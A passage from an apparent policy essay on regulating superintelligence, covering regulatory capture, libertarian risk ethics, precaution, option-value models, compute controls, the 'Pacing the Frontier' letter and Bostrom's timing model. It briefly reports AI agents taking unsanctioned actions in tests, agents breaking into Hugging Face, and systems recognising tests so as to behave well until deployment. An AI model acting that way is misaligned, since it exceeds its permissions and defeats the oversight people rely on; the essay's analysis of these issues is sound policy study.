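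The revenue exemption is good evidence that Anthropic was not trying to crush small startups in California, but the draft bill suggests that its later drafting was careless or worse. Congress could fix the problem by raising the threshold or tying it to the largest recent training runs. Sacks seems to agree that a fix is possible. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). But even a well-chosen threshold would not protect a growing company, which would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

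Critics also doubt that the evaluators would be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR, which Amodei suggested as an evaluator, takes no money from AI companies but gets some from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Karpf, who wants more regulation, worries that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He notes that bank supervisors can do a similar job because the government requires banks to admit them.

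People who fear regulatory capture can draw opposite conclusions. Sacks wants to prevent the creation of a new regulator, while Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI do not design. Townhall suggests product liability, because its cost grows with the harm a product does and so does not burden small firms disproportionately. Liability would work for ordinary accidents, but it fails for extinction, as Joy's insurance scheme does.

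Some objectors fear officials as much as companies. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials in the Biden administration told him AI would be limited to two or three large companies working closely with the government, and that he should not fund startups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats his account, but it is his recollection of private meetings, and he says part of it is a paraphrase.

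Regulatory capture is a strong objection to licensing, because incumbents may be able to influence who gets a licence. It is a weaker objection to a ban on anyone building superintelligence, since the ban would apply to Anthropic too, although companies that already sell strong models might welcome the protection. The danger could also be real even if a company profits from warning about it. Sacks himself said in May 2025 that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate concern, but that people were exaggerating it without evidence.

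### McGinnis's case for supporting safe AI

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, wanted the government to do something, but not to prohibit research. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argues as follows:

1. AI that matches and then passes human intelligence is plausible.
2. It need not be hostile. Evolution made animals put their own welfare first, but AI will not be a direct product of evolution, so it need not want power.
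3. It may be indifferent to people, but indifference is much easier to cure than malice, because programmers can make AI give weight to human values.
4. Prohibition would fail. Strong AI can be reached by many routes, the research needs little equipment, and governments want its military benefits.
5. The government should therefore fund "friendly" AI, which will not autonomously harm humans. If friendly AI gets a head start, it can help people deal with more dangerous kinds.

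He also explained why Joy's oath for scientists would not work. Many scientists would refuse it because they did not share his forecast, and governments would not let their own scientists keep it. Even a willing scientist would find it hard to obey, since nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

McGinnis designed his alternative with Hayek's problem in mind. He admitted that the government did not know what requirements a friendly AI project should meet, or even how to define success well enough to offer a prize. He proposed grants instead, on the model of the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that promised both progress and safeguards. The programme would start small and grow only if it produced results. It would not forbid anyone's research, though a strict libertarian would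 still object that taxpayers have to fund it.

McGinnis wrote that AI research could be done in a garage, but that is no longer true of training the leading models. His third step also looks weaker now, because developers train models, partly by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and then test them, rather than writing in values line by line. McGinnis had conceded that AI could become dangerous if developers bred it through a tournament in which versions defeated one another, and rewarding whatever scores best is somewhat similar. Freedom Bunker reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs in late July, which suggests that the problem of indifference is not fully solved.

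McGinnis's proposal to fund safety research largely holds up despite these problems, because the funding is useful whether or not governments also restrict anything. But its usefulness is not a reason to reject restrictions. McGinnis wanted friendly AI to have a head start, and a government could provide one by funding it, slowing the alternatives, or both. He ruled out slowing them because he thought it impossible, so his argument against restrictions depends on the same doubtful premise as More's.

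### Imposing a risk on people who have not agreed

Suppose a developer believes that its next system has a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. On that estimate, each of the about 8 billion people alive faces a one-in-ten chance of death, and the expected number of deaths is 800 million. Most of these people have never heard of the developer, and none of them has meaningfully agreed to the risk.

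Nozick devoted a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to risks of this general kind. He saw that a theory of natural rights has trouble with them. Banning every action that might violate someone's rights would mean nobody may drive a car, but allowing any risk as long as people pay for the damage later would let them do terrible things to others. Nozick thought paying afterwards was not good enough in general, partly because people would live in fear, and nobody would compensate those who were frightened but unharmed.

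Nozick's solution was to let people prohibit some risky acts but often require them to compensate whoever they restrict. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) describes how he used this to defend the state. People who enforce their own idea of justice put their neighbours at great risk, so a dominant protection agency may stop them, but it owes them compensation. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this defence fails at every step. If Warren is right, the state loses this justification, but the developer's case is no stronger, because people would still have a right to defend themselves in a world without states.

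Compensation might also be less than the developer hopes. Nozick's main example was a person with epilepsy whom others forbid to drive. Most people drive and depend on it, so the ban leaves that person worse off than others, and those it makes safer should compensate them for that disadvantage. He deliberately excluded from compensation someone who plays Russian roulette on unwilling victims and someone who uses an unusually dangerous manufacturing process. Building superintelligence is much more like the dangerous manufacturing process than like driving to work. On that reading, people may stop the developer without owing it compensation.

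Payment after the disaster would be impossible, and the developer could not realistically buy the right to proceed beforehand. American agencies value a life at more than $10 million. Even at $1 million, compensating everyone in the world for a 10 per cent risk of death would cost $100,000 per person, or $800 trillion in all, which is about seven years of world output.

A few libertarian principles might still permit the project. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), the anarchist Murray Rothbard rejected Nozick's chapter. He thought that once fear of other people's risky conduct justified force, almost any tyranny could follow. He would allow force only against an actual or imminent attack. Under that rule, the developer may continue until its system is about to harm someone. The rule guards against real abuses, but it assumes that people can still act when an attack is imminent. They may not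 be able to, because a system intelligent enough to pose a threat might also hide it.

Libertarians who care mainly about results could say that the benefits outweigh the 800 million expected deaths. This answer is coherent, but it abandons the claim that individuals have rights which others may not override for a greater good. The decision then depends on weighing benefits against deaths, which a government can also do.

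Others would dispute the 10 per cent figure. If the true risk were one in 100,000, the expected number of deaths would still be 80,000, but each person's risk would be well below an American's annual risk of dying on the road, about one in 8,500. Libertarians accept the risk from other drivers, so they could consistently accept this one. Much therefore depends on the estimate, which nobody can make reliably. But the developer in the example believes the higher figure, so it cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others are more optimistic.

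Sacks has made a similar argument against Amodei. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that if Amodei really thinks the most advanced AI might wipe everyone out, Amodei should not be in charge of Anthropic. Amodei rejects the idea of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster and says the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei is right that choices can change the odds, and that is a good reason to lower the risk, but it does not explain why anyone may impose the risk that remains.

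The best libertarian excuse for building a risky system is probably defence of others. If a rival would certainly build a system with a 20 per cent risk, and a more careful developer could build one first with a 10 per cent risk, the careful developer makes everyone safer by doing so. But every developer can tell itself that it is the careful one, and joining the race may make the rival hurry. The argument also gives no reason to object to a government stopping both developers, if it can.

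### Libertarians who accept limits

Some people with strong libertarian sympathies have accepted this conclusion. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described his outlook as a kind of techno-libertarianism that would accept some government intervention now to prevent a much greater loss of freedom later. In *d/acc: one year later*, published in January 2025, he suggested making AI users, developers and owners liable for harm. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which could approve either all the chips or none.

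The last detail answers much of the complaint about capture, because officials could not switch off one company and spare its competitor. It does much less to solve the problem of dispersed knowledge. A cut of that size would stop research into new medicines as well as superintelligence, and the people who ordered it would have to recognise the critical moment when it came.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's views on policy have changed more. He co-founded the Singularity Institute, which, according to McGinnis in 2010, thought relinquishment infeasible and preferred that the government leave AI alone. But in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, who now runs the renamed institute, called for an international ban on developing superintelligence. They expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, so the dispute over how small a risk a person may impose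 on others hardly affects their argument. Yudkowsky still favours far less regulation of most other technologies.

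## When to act: burden of proof and the timing of regulation

Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure that superintelligence would lead to disaster that they hardly need a rule for acting under uncertainty. Most people are unsure, and a government that waits for certainty may get it too late to act on it. It therefore matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof, and what happens while nobody can meet it.

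### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, is that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. Its weak form means only that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Governments endorsed this form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Few people object to the weak form, because a government that accepts it still has to decide how likely the harm is and whether preventing it is worthwhile.

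In its strong form, the precautionary principle forbids development until the developer has shown that it is safe. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature came close to this, stating that activities should not proceed if people do not fully understand their potential harm. The Future of Life Institute also takes a strong form in its call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause falls between the weak and strong forms, because its signatories wanted a halt but did not make restarting depend on proof of safety. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes them as following the precautionary principle, which it defines as slowing down and learning more when an activity could cause irreparable harm.

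The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option. If a regulator approves a new drug too early, patients may die from it, but if the regulator holds it back, others may die without it. Nobody can prove either choice safe, so the principle, taken literally, rules out both. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice some risks and ignore others. Someone who wants no superintelligence until it is proven safe should similarly explain why waiting needs no such proof, when people will die in the meantime from diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

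One reply is that catastrophic and irreversible harms deserve separate treatment, and Sunstein himself accepted a version of this. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner drew on John Rawls to argue that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when people cannot put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, find the worst outcome unacceptable, and care fairly little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. He added that the threat must be realistic.

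Superintelligence meets the first two conditions well if the threat is realistic. The third is doubtful, because someone with a fatal illness cares a lot about a possible cure. A temporary delay meets it better than a permanent ban, since humanity could still have most of the gains later. Gardiner's rule also requires the cautious option to be safer. If a nuclear war or an engineered plague could end humanity during the delay, both options have the same worst outcome, and people have to go back to estimating probabilities.

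### The proactionary principle

Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. He started from the value of the freedom to innovate and argued that anyone who wanted to restrict it should rely on the available science rather than popular fears, count the benefits people would lose, and keep any restriction in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm.

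More's principle is quite close to the weak precautionary principle. Both allow a government to act before it has proof, and both require it to consider the cost. More's real disagreement is with the strong form, over what should happen while the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that experts put the risk from a new AI system anywhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent, and that no study will narrow the range soon. Whether the developer may continue then depends only on who bears the burden of proof. The strong precautionary principle requires the developer to stop because it cannot show that the risk is low, whereas More's principle lets it continue because the regulator cannot show that the risk is high.

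Some people who worry about AI partly share More's starting point. A commenter on the forum post *Let's think about slowing down AI* argued that the benefits of past progress should create "a huge prior against stopping" almost any technology. A prior is an initial estimate that people revise as evidence comes in, so it is easier to overcome than a fixed burden of proof. But people could usually correct the mistakes they made with past technologies, and the record of those technologies is good evidence only about new ones that resemble them.

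### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects both principles. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead, which oil companies began adding to petrol in the 1920s. Engines and refineries came to depend on it. The United States began removing it in the 1970s and did not finish removing it from fuel for ordinary cars until 1996.

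People who want early regulation stress the second half of the dilemma, and their opponents stress the first. Opponents can point out that AI companies did not take the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter and have since released models far more capable than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so the pause might have protected nobody. Supporters of early regulation can answer that stopping has become harder since then, because companies have built data centres that will be profitable only if AI keeps improving.

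The date of a pause also affects how much people can do with it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a commenter who thinks a year's pause at GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commenter thinks another six months now "might decide how this goes", because AI agents have made the best safety researchers so much faster. This is a good reason to pause late, if governments can still do it by then.

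Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to keep looking for mistakes. For AI, a government could follow this advice by preparing the means of restraint early and deciding later whether to use them.

### Option value and gradual adoption

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a benefit of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of doing permanent harm of 50. Adopting it now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 9 but reveals whether the technology is harmful, a harmful technology can be rejected, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Waiting is then better, even though adopting now is also worthwhile on average. But if nothing is learned during the year, waiting is worth only 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 50 = 3.1, which is less than adopting now.

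*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to a whole economy. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, had signed the 2023 pause letter. In the paper's model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which counts as a disaster. A disaster damages the sectors using the new technology in proportion to how capable it is, and some of them cannot switch back to the old one. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

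In their main example, a sector should adopt the new technology once

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N* / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *O* and *N* are what the sector produces in a year with the old and the new technology, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the rates at which the two technologies improve. *μ* is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. *δ* is the damage as a multiple of output, and *ρ* is society's discount rate. The left side is what the sector gains this year. The right side is the chance that the sector becomes trapped this year, multiplied by everything it would then lose.

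In the paper's example, the chance of disaster starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, the average wait is 20 years. The example also assumes that half of the sectors using the technology would be trapped, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The discount rate is 4 per cent a year, and the old technology improves at 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves at 3.8 per cent, then after ten years without a disaster it produces about 20 per cent more than the old one, and the chance of disaster has fallen to about 13 per cent. By the formula, the least dangerous sector then gains 0.20 of its old annual output and has an expected loss of 0.16, so it should adopt. The most dangerous sector would gain the same amount but has an expected loss of about 8, so it should wait. Full adoption takes almost 60 years.

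If the new technology improves at only 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. A technology that improves faster should therefore be adopted more slowly, which is the paper's most surprising result. This is because the damage grows with the technology, and because fast growth makes the distant future more important, so a few years' delay matters little by comparison. But the result also depends on the assumption that the damage keeps growing forever and nobody learns to repair it. With growth of 3.8 per cent and a discount rate of 4 per cent, society counts permanent damage as 500 times one year's damage, against about 71 times with growth of 2.6 per cent.

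Private firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each sector according to the danger there, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safer.

They acknowledge how much their conclusions depend on their assumptions. People in the model learn by waiting. If they learned mainly by using the technology, some early adoption would be worthwhile as an experiment. If the damage were smaller than the benefits, faster improvement would call for faster adoption. Effective rules against misuse could also make faster adoption the better choice. The model also leaves out rival countries that might adopt first.

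The model has two further problems when applied to superintelligence. First, it assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, so it supports slow adoption but does not directly support a pause in training. AI development can be dangerous by itself, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Second, the model counts every year without a disaster as evidence of safety, which is reasonable if the danger stays the same as the technology improves. If the danger comes only with more capable systems, ten years without a disaster from weaker ones are not very reassuring.

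### How governments could lose the option

Waiting is useful only if governments can still act afterwards. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares runs, argues that they may soon be unable to. He considers a system in which states forbid training above a set amount of compute, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and inspect one another. He lists 15 developments that could defeat this system and rates five as almost impossible to reverse.

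Hardware is still fairly easy to track, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and most computing power is in a small number of large data centres. But smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading the chips more widely. Even a small share of the total, if hidden, could be enough for one large, secret training run.

Better algorithms make the limit on compute less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and controlling compute would probably fail entirely if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

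The most serious loss would come from a dangerous model that already existed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models, the numbers that make up the trained model, take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If the developer published the weights or a thief leaked them, stopping people from using the model could become practically impossible.

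Barnett wants governments to find out now where AI chips are, steer small buyers towards renting computing power, and keep chip-making equipment in a small number of countries. He also wants companies to report their models' capabilities, and American and Chinese officials to start sharing information. None of this would halt development, and he thinks it would cost relatively little.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and concludes that governments should act early. This argument would apply in almost any year, so the case for hurrying now depends on the trends he describes. Those trends also create a problem for his proposals. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if its only danger is that it could help build a harmful one, and he thinks letting anyone develop such a model may already forfeit the option. Chip tracking would not prevent that.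 To keep the option fully open, a government might have to stop some training before deciding whether stopping was justified.

### Carlsmith's case for building the brakes

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, defends the ability to slow down as one part of a larger effort to make AI safe. Safety work takes time, and he argues that if developers do not have enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe, they will eventually build something that destroys humanity. In his view, someone who admits that survival might require a slowdown but opposes any slowdown has in effect planned for everyone to die in that case. Carlsmith calls preparing the means to slow down "building the brakes", and thinks a person can support it while hoping never to need the brakes.

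Carlsmith also tries to estimate how long a delay is worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of people worldwide die each year, and he puts the existential risk from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence ended both dangers, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this is easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades. Bostrom's timing model, which considers only people alive today, generally supports shorter delays.

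For the same reason, Carlsmith rejects very strict conditions for ending a pause, such as a formal proof of safety. Once the risk from AI is falling very slowly, further waiting may add more danger than it removes. This is similar to Sunstein's objection, but Carlsmith wants governments to be able to slow AI down.

Carlsmith doubts that rival countries must always race. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 per cent if only your rival does, and 10 per cent if neither does. If you expect your rival to rush, you have a reason to rush first. If you expect it to wait, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so you may well prefer to wait too. Reliable ways to slow or stop development could help each country believe that the other will wait, but they would not help with a government that thinks the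 danger is imaginary.

He concedes that international restraint has drawbacks. He worries most that it could concentrate power in a single joint project or a dominant country. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, as aviation regulators do with aircraft, but rival countries have no neutral regulator, and an inspector who examined an American model might pass its secrets to China. Democracies could also lose their lead to authoritarian states. To be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, governments would need surveillance that he calls "extremely scary in itself".

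Without that surveillance, compute controls would not work for long. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, the rival with a hundredth would need only about 14 months. Research would probably slow during a pause, but these figures make a pause of decades look unrealistic. Carlsmith thinks a few extra years would be valuable enough to justify a serious attempt.

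### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) stresses in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

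Amodei and Pachocki signed, and both of their companies endorsed the letter. Altman said on a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A count quoted by Mowshowitz suggests that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. This shows serious concern among prominent researchers, but not what most employees think.

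Because the request was so limited, people could sign it while disagreeing about whether a slowdown was necessary. Soares found it too soft. He compared AI to a bridge that some experts thought had a 2 to 20 per cent chance of disaster and others more than 90 per cent, and said officials would close it immediately. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* attacked the letter from the other side, arguing that nobody could check whether China was complying, so only the United States would slow down, and that cancer patients might miss new treatments. The claim that nobody could check China's compliance is too strong for large data centres, which satellites can see and which use a lot of electricity, but much more convincing for secret work on algorithms.

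### Whether governments would use the brakes too readily

Dossier also objects to giving a committee discretionary power over the pace of AI. Even a critic who trusted today's committee could worry that a power, once created, tends to get used. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments gain powers in emergencies and keep some of them afterwards. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors renewed it for more than four decades.

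Events after the letter give this worry some support. By mid-September Amodei was asking companies to actually slow down, and White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that major developers backed him. But nobody had built the new tools by then, and the summer's accidents may explain his request better than the letter does.

A government that builds brakes for AI will pass them on to its successors, who might use them to protect a favoured company or to delay AI indefinitely. In economic theory, an option is never worth less than nothing, because its holder can decline to use it, but this assumes that the holder wants what the builder wanted. Even one of the letter's signatories, an OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, promised to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". The brakes are worth building only if the harm they are likely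 to prevent is greater than their cost plus the harm they are likely to do if misused. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe could reasonably decide against them.

Even if a government refused to build precise tools for halting AI development, it could still panic and cut the power to every data centre in the country. Mowshowitz argues that without preparation, countries will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. In Barnett's example, if monitors can tell training apart from ordinary use, states can stop the training of new models while people keep using existing ones. Otherwise, states might have to switch the chips off. More precise tools would therefore do less damage, but officials might use them more often for that reason.

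Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an end date. That date would need to cover monitoring as well as any pause. Barnett wants new chips to work only if their location can be securely verified, and whoever controlled that check could still disable the chips after a pause ended.

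## What delay costs and what it buys

A government that can slow AI down still has to decide for how long, weighing any gain in safety against the deaths that occur in the meantime. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, and superintelligence might have saved many of them. In 2000, Max More cited the suffering of the sick in arguing against Joy, but he didn't calculate how long a delay would be worthwhile. Bostrom attempts that calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

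The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation will die anyway. His conclusions surprised many readers, since he is best known for warning about human extinction. He takes a person-affecting view in his calculation, counting only people alive today. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, for later work.

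### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that without it people would live another 40 years on average, roughly life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that with it medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average.

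Suppose that launching also carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises expected lifespan if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. The general condition, which allows for changes in the quality of life, is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40 in this example), and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life afterwards were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life and did not improve its quality, the limit would be 33 per cent.

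The 97 per cent figure is based only on the average number of years lived. At that risk, a person has a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years, which averages out at 42 years, but hardly anyone would give up an ordinary life for that chance. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. He is partly to blame for the confusion, since the paper's heading for these figures begins "Acceptable AI-risk".

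### How long to wait

If safety work reduces the risk over time, waiting may be better than either launching now or never launching. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *s* each year. The expected years of life from launching at time *t* are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + *e*^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀*e*^(−*st*)) / *m*₁

The first part is the time people live while they wait. The second part is the chance that a person is still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by life expectancy afterwards. *E*(*t*) is highest when its slope is zero, which happens when the current risk *p* satisfies

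*s* × *p* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*), or *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

The left side of the first equation is what people gain by waiting a little longer, which is almost entirely the fall in risk. The right side is what they lose because some people who would have survived the launch die before it happens. If the risk is 50 per cent and *s* is 0.1, another year cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. About 2.5 per cent of people die that year, but the launch would have killed half of them anyway, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is better. Once the risk has fallen to 19 per cent, the two sides are equal and it is time to launch.

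This agrees with the paper's appendix, where Bostrom calls the rate *r* instead of *s*. He derives it from the percentage by which risk falls each year, so a rate of 0.1 means a cut of about 9.5 per cent a year and a rate of 1 means a cut of about 63 per cent.

However, Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 1 in 40 per year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. The actual number is lower because most people alive today will not die for several decades. The table shows how much this matters if the starting risk is 50 per cent.

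| Rate at which risk falls (*s*) | Wait with Bostrom's death rate (2.5% a year) | Wait with today's actual death rate (0.75% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 25 years |
| 0.1 | 9 years | 21 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 4 years |

The right answer is somewhere between the two columns, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. Bostrom's conclusion that most delays should be fairly short is therefore weaker than it looks, at least when safety work is slow.

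Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Very fast progress makes the risk low after a short wait, and if progress is very slow, people would die waiting for little reduction in risk. The longest waits are justified when progress is in between. With a 50 per cent starting risk and Bostrom's death rate, the longest wait is a little under ten years, which applies if the risk falls by about 8 per cent a year.

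### What people want from a longer life

Bostrom then changes three assumptions about what people value. He first discounts later years at 3 per cent a year, then makes each year after a successful launch twice as good as a year now, and finally lets each extra year add a little less value than the one before. The table gives the best wait before launch at different starting risks if safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

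| Assumptions | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years discounted | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years add less and less | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting makes launching now much less attractive compared with never launching. At 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch count for about 33, and the 40 years expected without a launch count for about 18. The highest risk at which launching is better than never launching therefore drops from 97 to about 44 per cent. Discounting also affects the best waiting time much more when safety work is slow. If the risk starts at 80 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait rises from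 14 to 76 years. If life after the launch is good enough, however, discounting can favour launching sooner, because people who discount the future prefer to have that better life earlier.

For the last row, Bostrom relies on health economists' estimates of how people value extra years. Those estimates come from people thinking about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether they apply to someone choosing between 400 and 1,400 years of life.

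Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worst off would mean launching earlier. Old or seriously ill people cannot wait long, and poor or miserable people have less to lose. He thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

This argument depends on who counts as badly off. Some people think a life of about 70 years is complete and anyone who dies younger has missed out. On that view, the young have the strongest claim, and they would do better with a longer delay. Bostrom replies that people undervalue extra years in old age because old age now often means illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. I think that is good evidence that old people want to live, but not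 of how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to do so. Bostrom thinks old people's concern for their grandchildren roughly cancels out, because younger people also care about their parents.

The argument also assumes that the worst off would receive the treatments. A commenter on LessWrong asked what would happen if only about 3,000 billionaires received them. The world's average life expectancy would then rise by a few hours, and nearly everyone would have taken the risk without benefiting.

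### Moving fast, then pausing

In the simplest version of the model, safety work proceeds at the same rate whether or not superintelligence exists. Bostrom thinks it would go faster once developers had a system ready to launch, because they could study the system and use it to help with the research. He therefore splits the wait into the time before such a system exists and a deliberate pause afterwards.

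In Bostrom's main examples, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then by 25 per cent over the next year. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and to 2 per cent a year after that. On these figures, a pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk almost in half, while five more years at 5 per cent would cut the remaining risk by less than a quarter. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards a capable system and being ready to pause briefly before deploying it widely.

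This advice follows largely from the assumed rates of progress. Many of the best pauses last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are exactly the times at which he assumes progress slows. The general idea is sensible, since people can usually test a real system better than an imagined one, but the model gives no independent evidence for a pause of any particular length.

The risks at launch are also very high. Suppose that a system would be ready in five years and that launching it as soon as it was ready would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. If developers could get the system ready today, the best plan under the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have been ready. The risk of extinction at launch would then be about 26 per cent.

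Bostrom adds safety tests in another version of the model. The starting risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Developers test the system each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the current risk. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly increases the risk, but people still do better on average because systems that look safe can launch sooner.

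A real test could be much less informative. A system that recognised a test might behave well until it was deployed, and Olle Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* points to growing evidence that AI systems are beginning to recognise when they are being watched. Bostrom's model also puts all the danger from a new system at launch, but a dangerous system could do harm while its developer was still testing it, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

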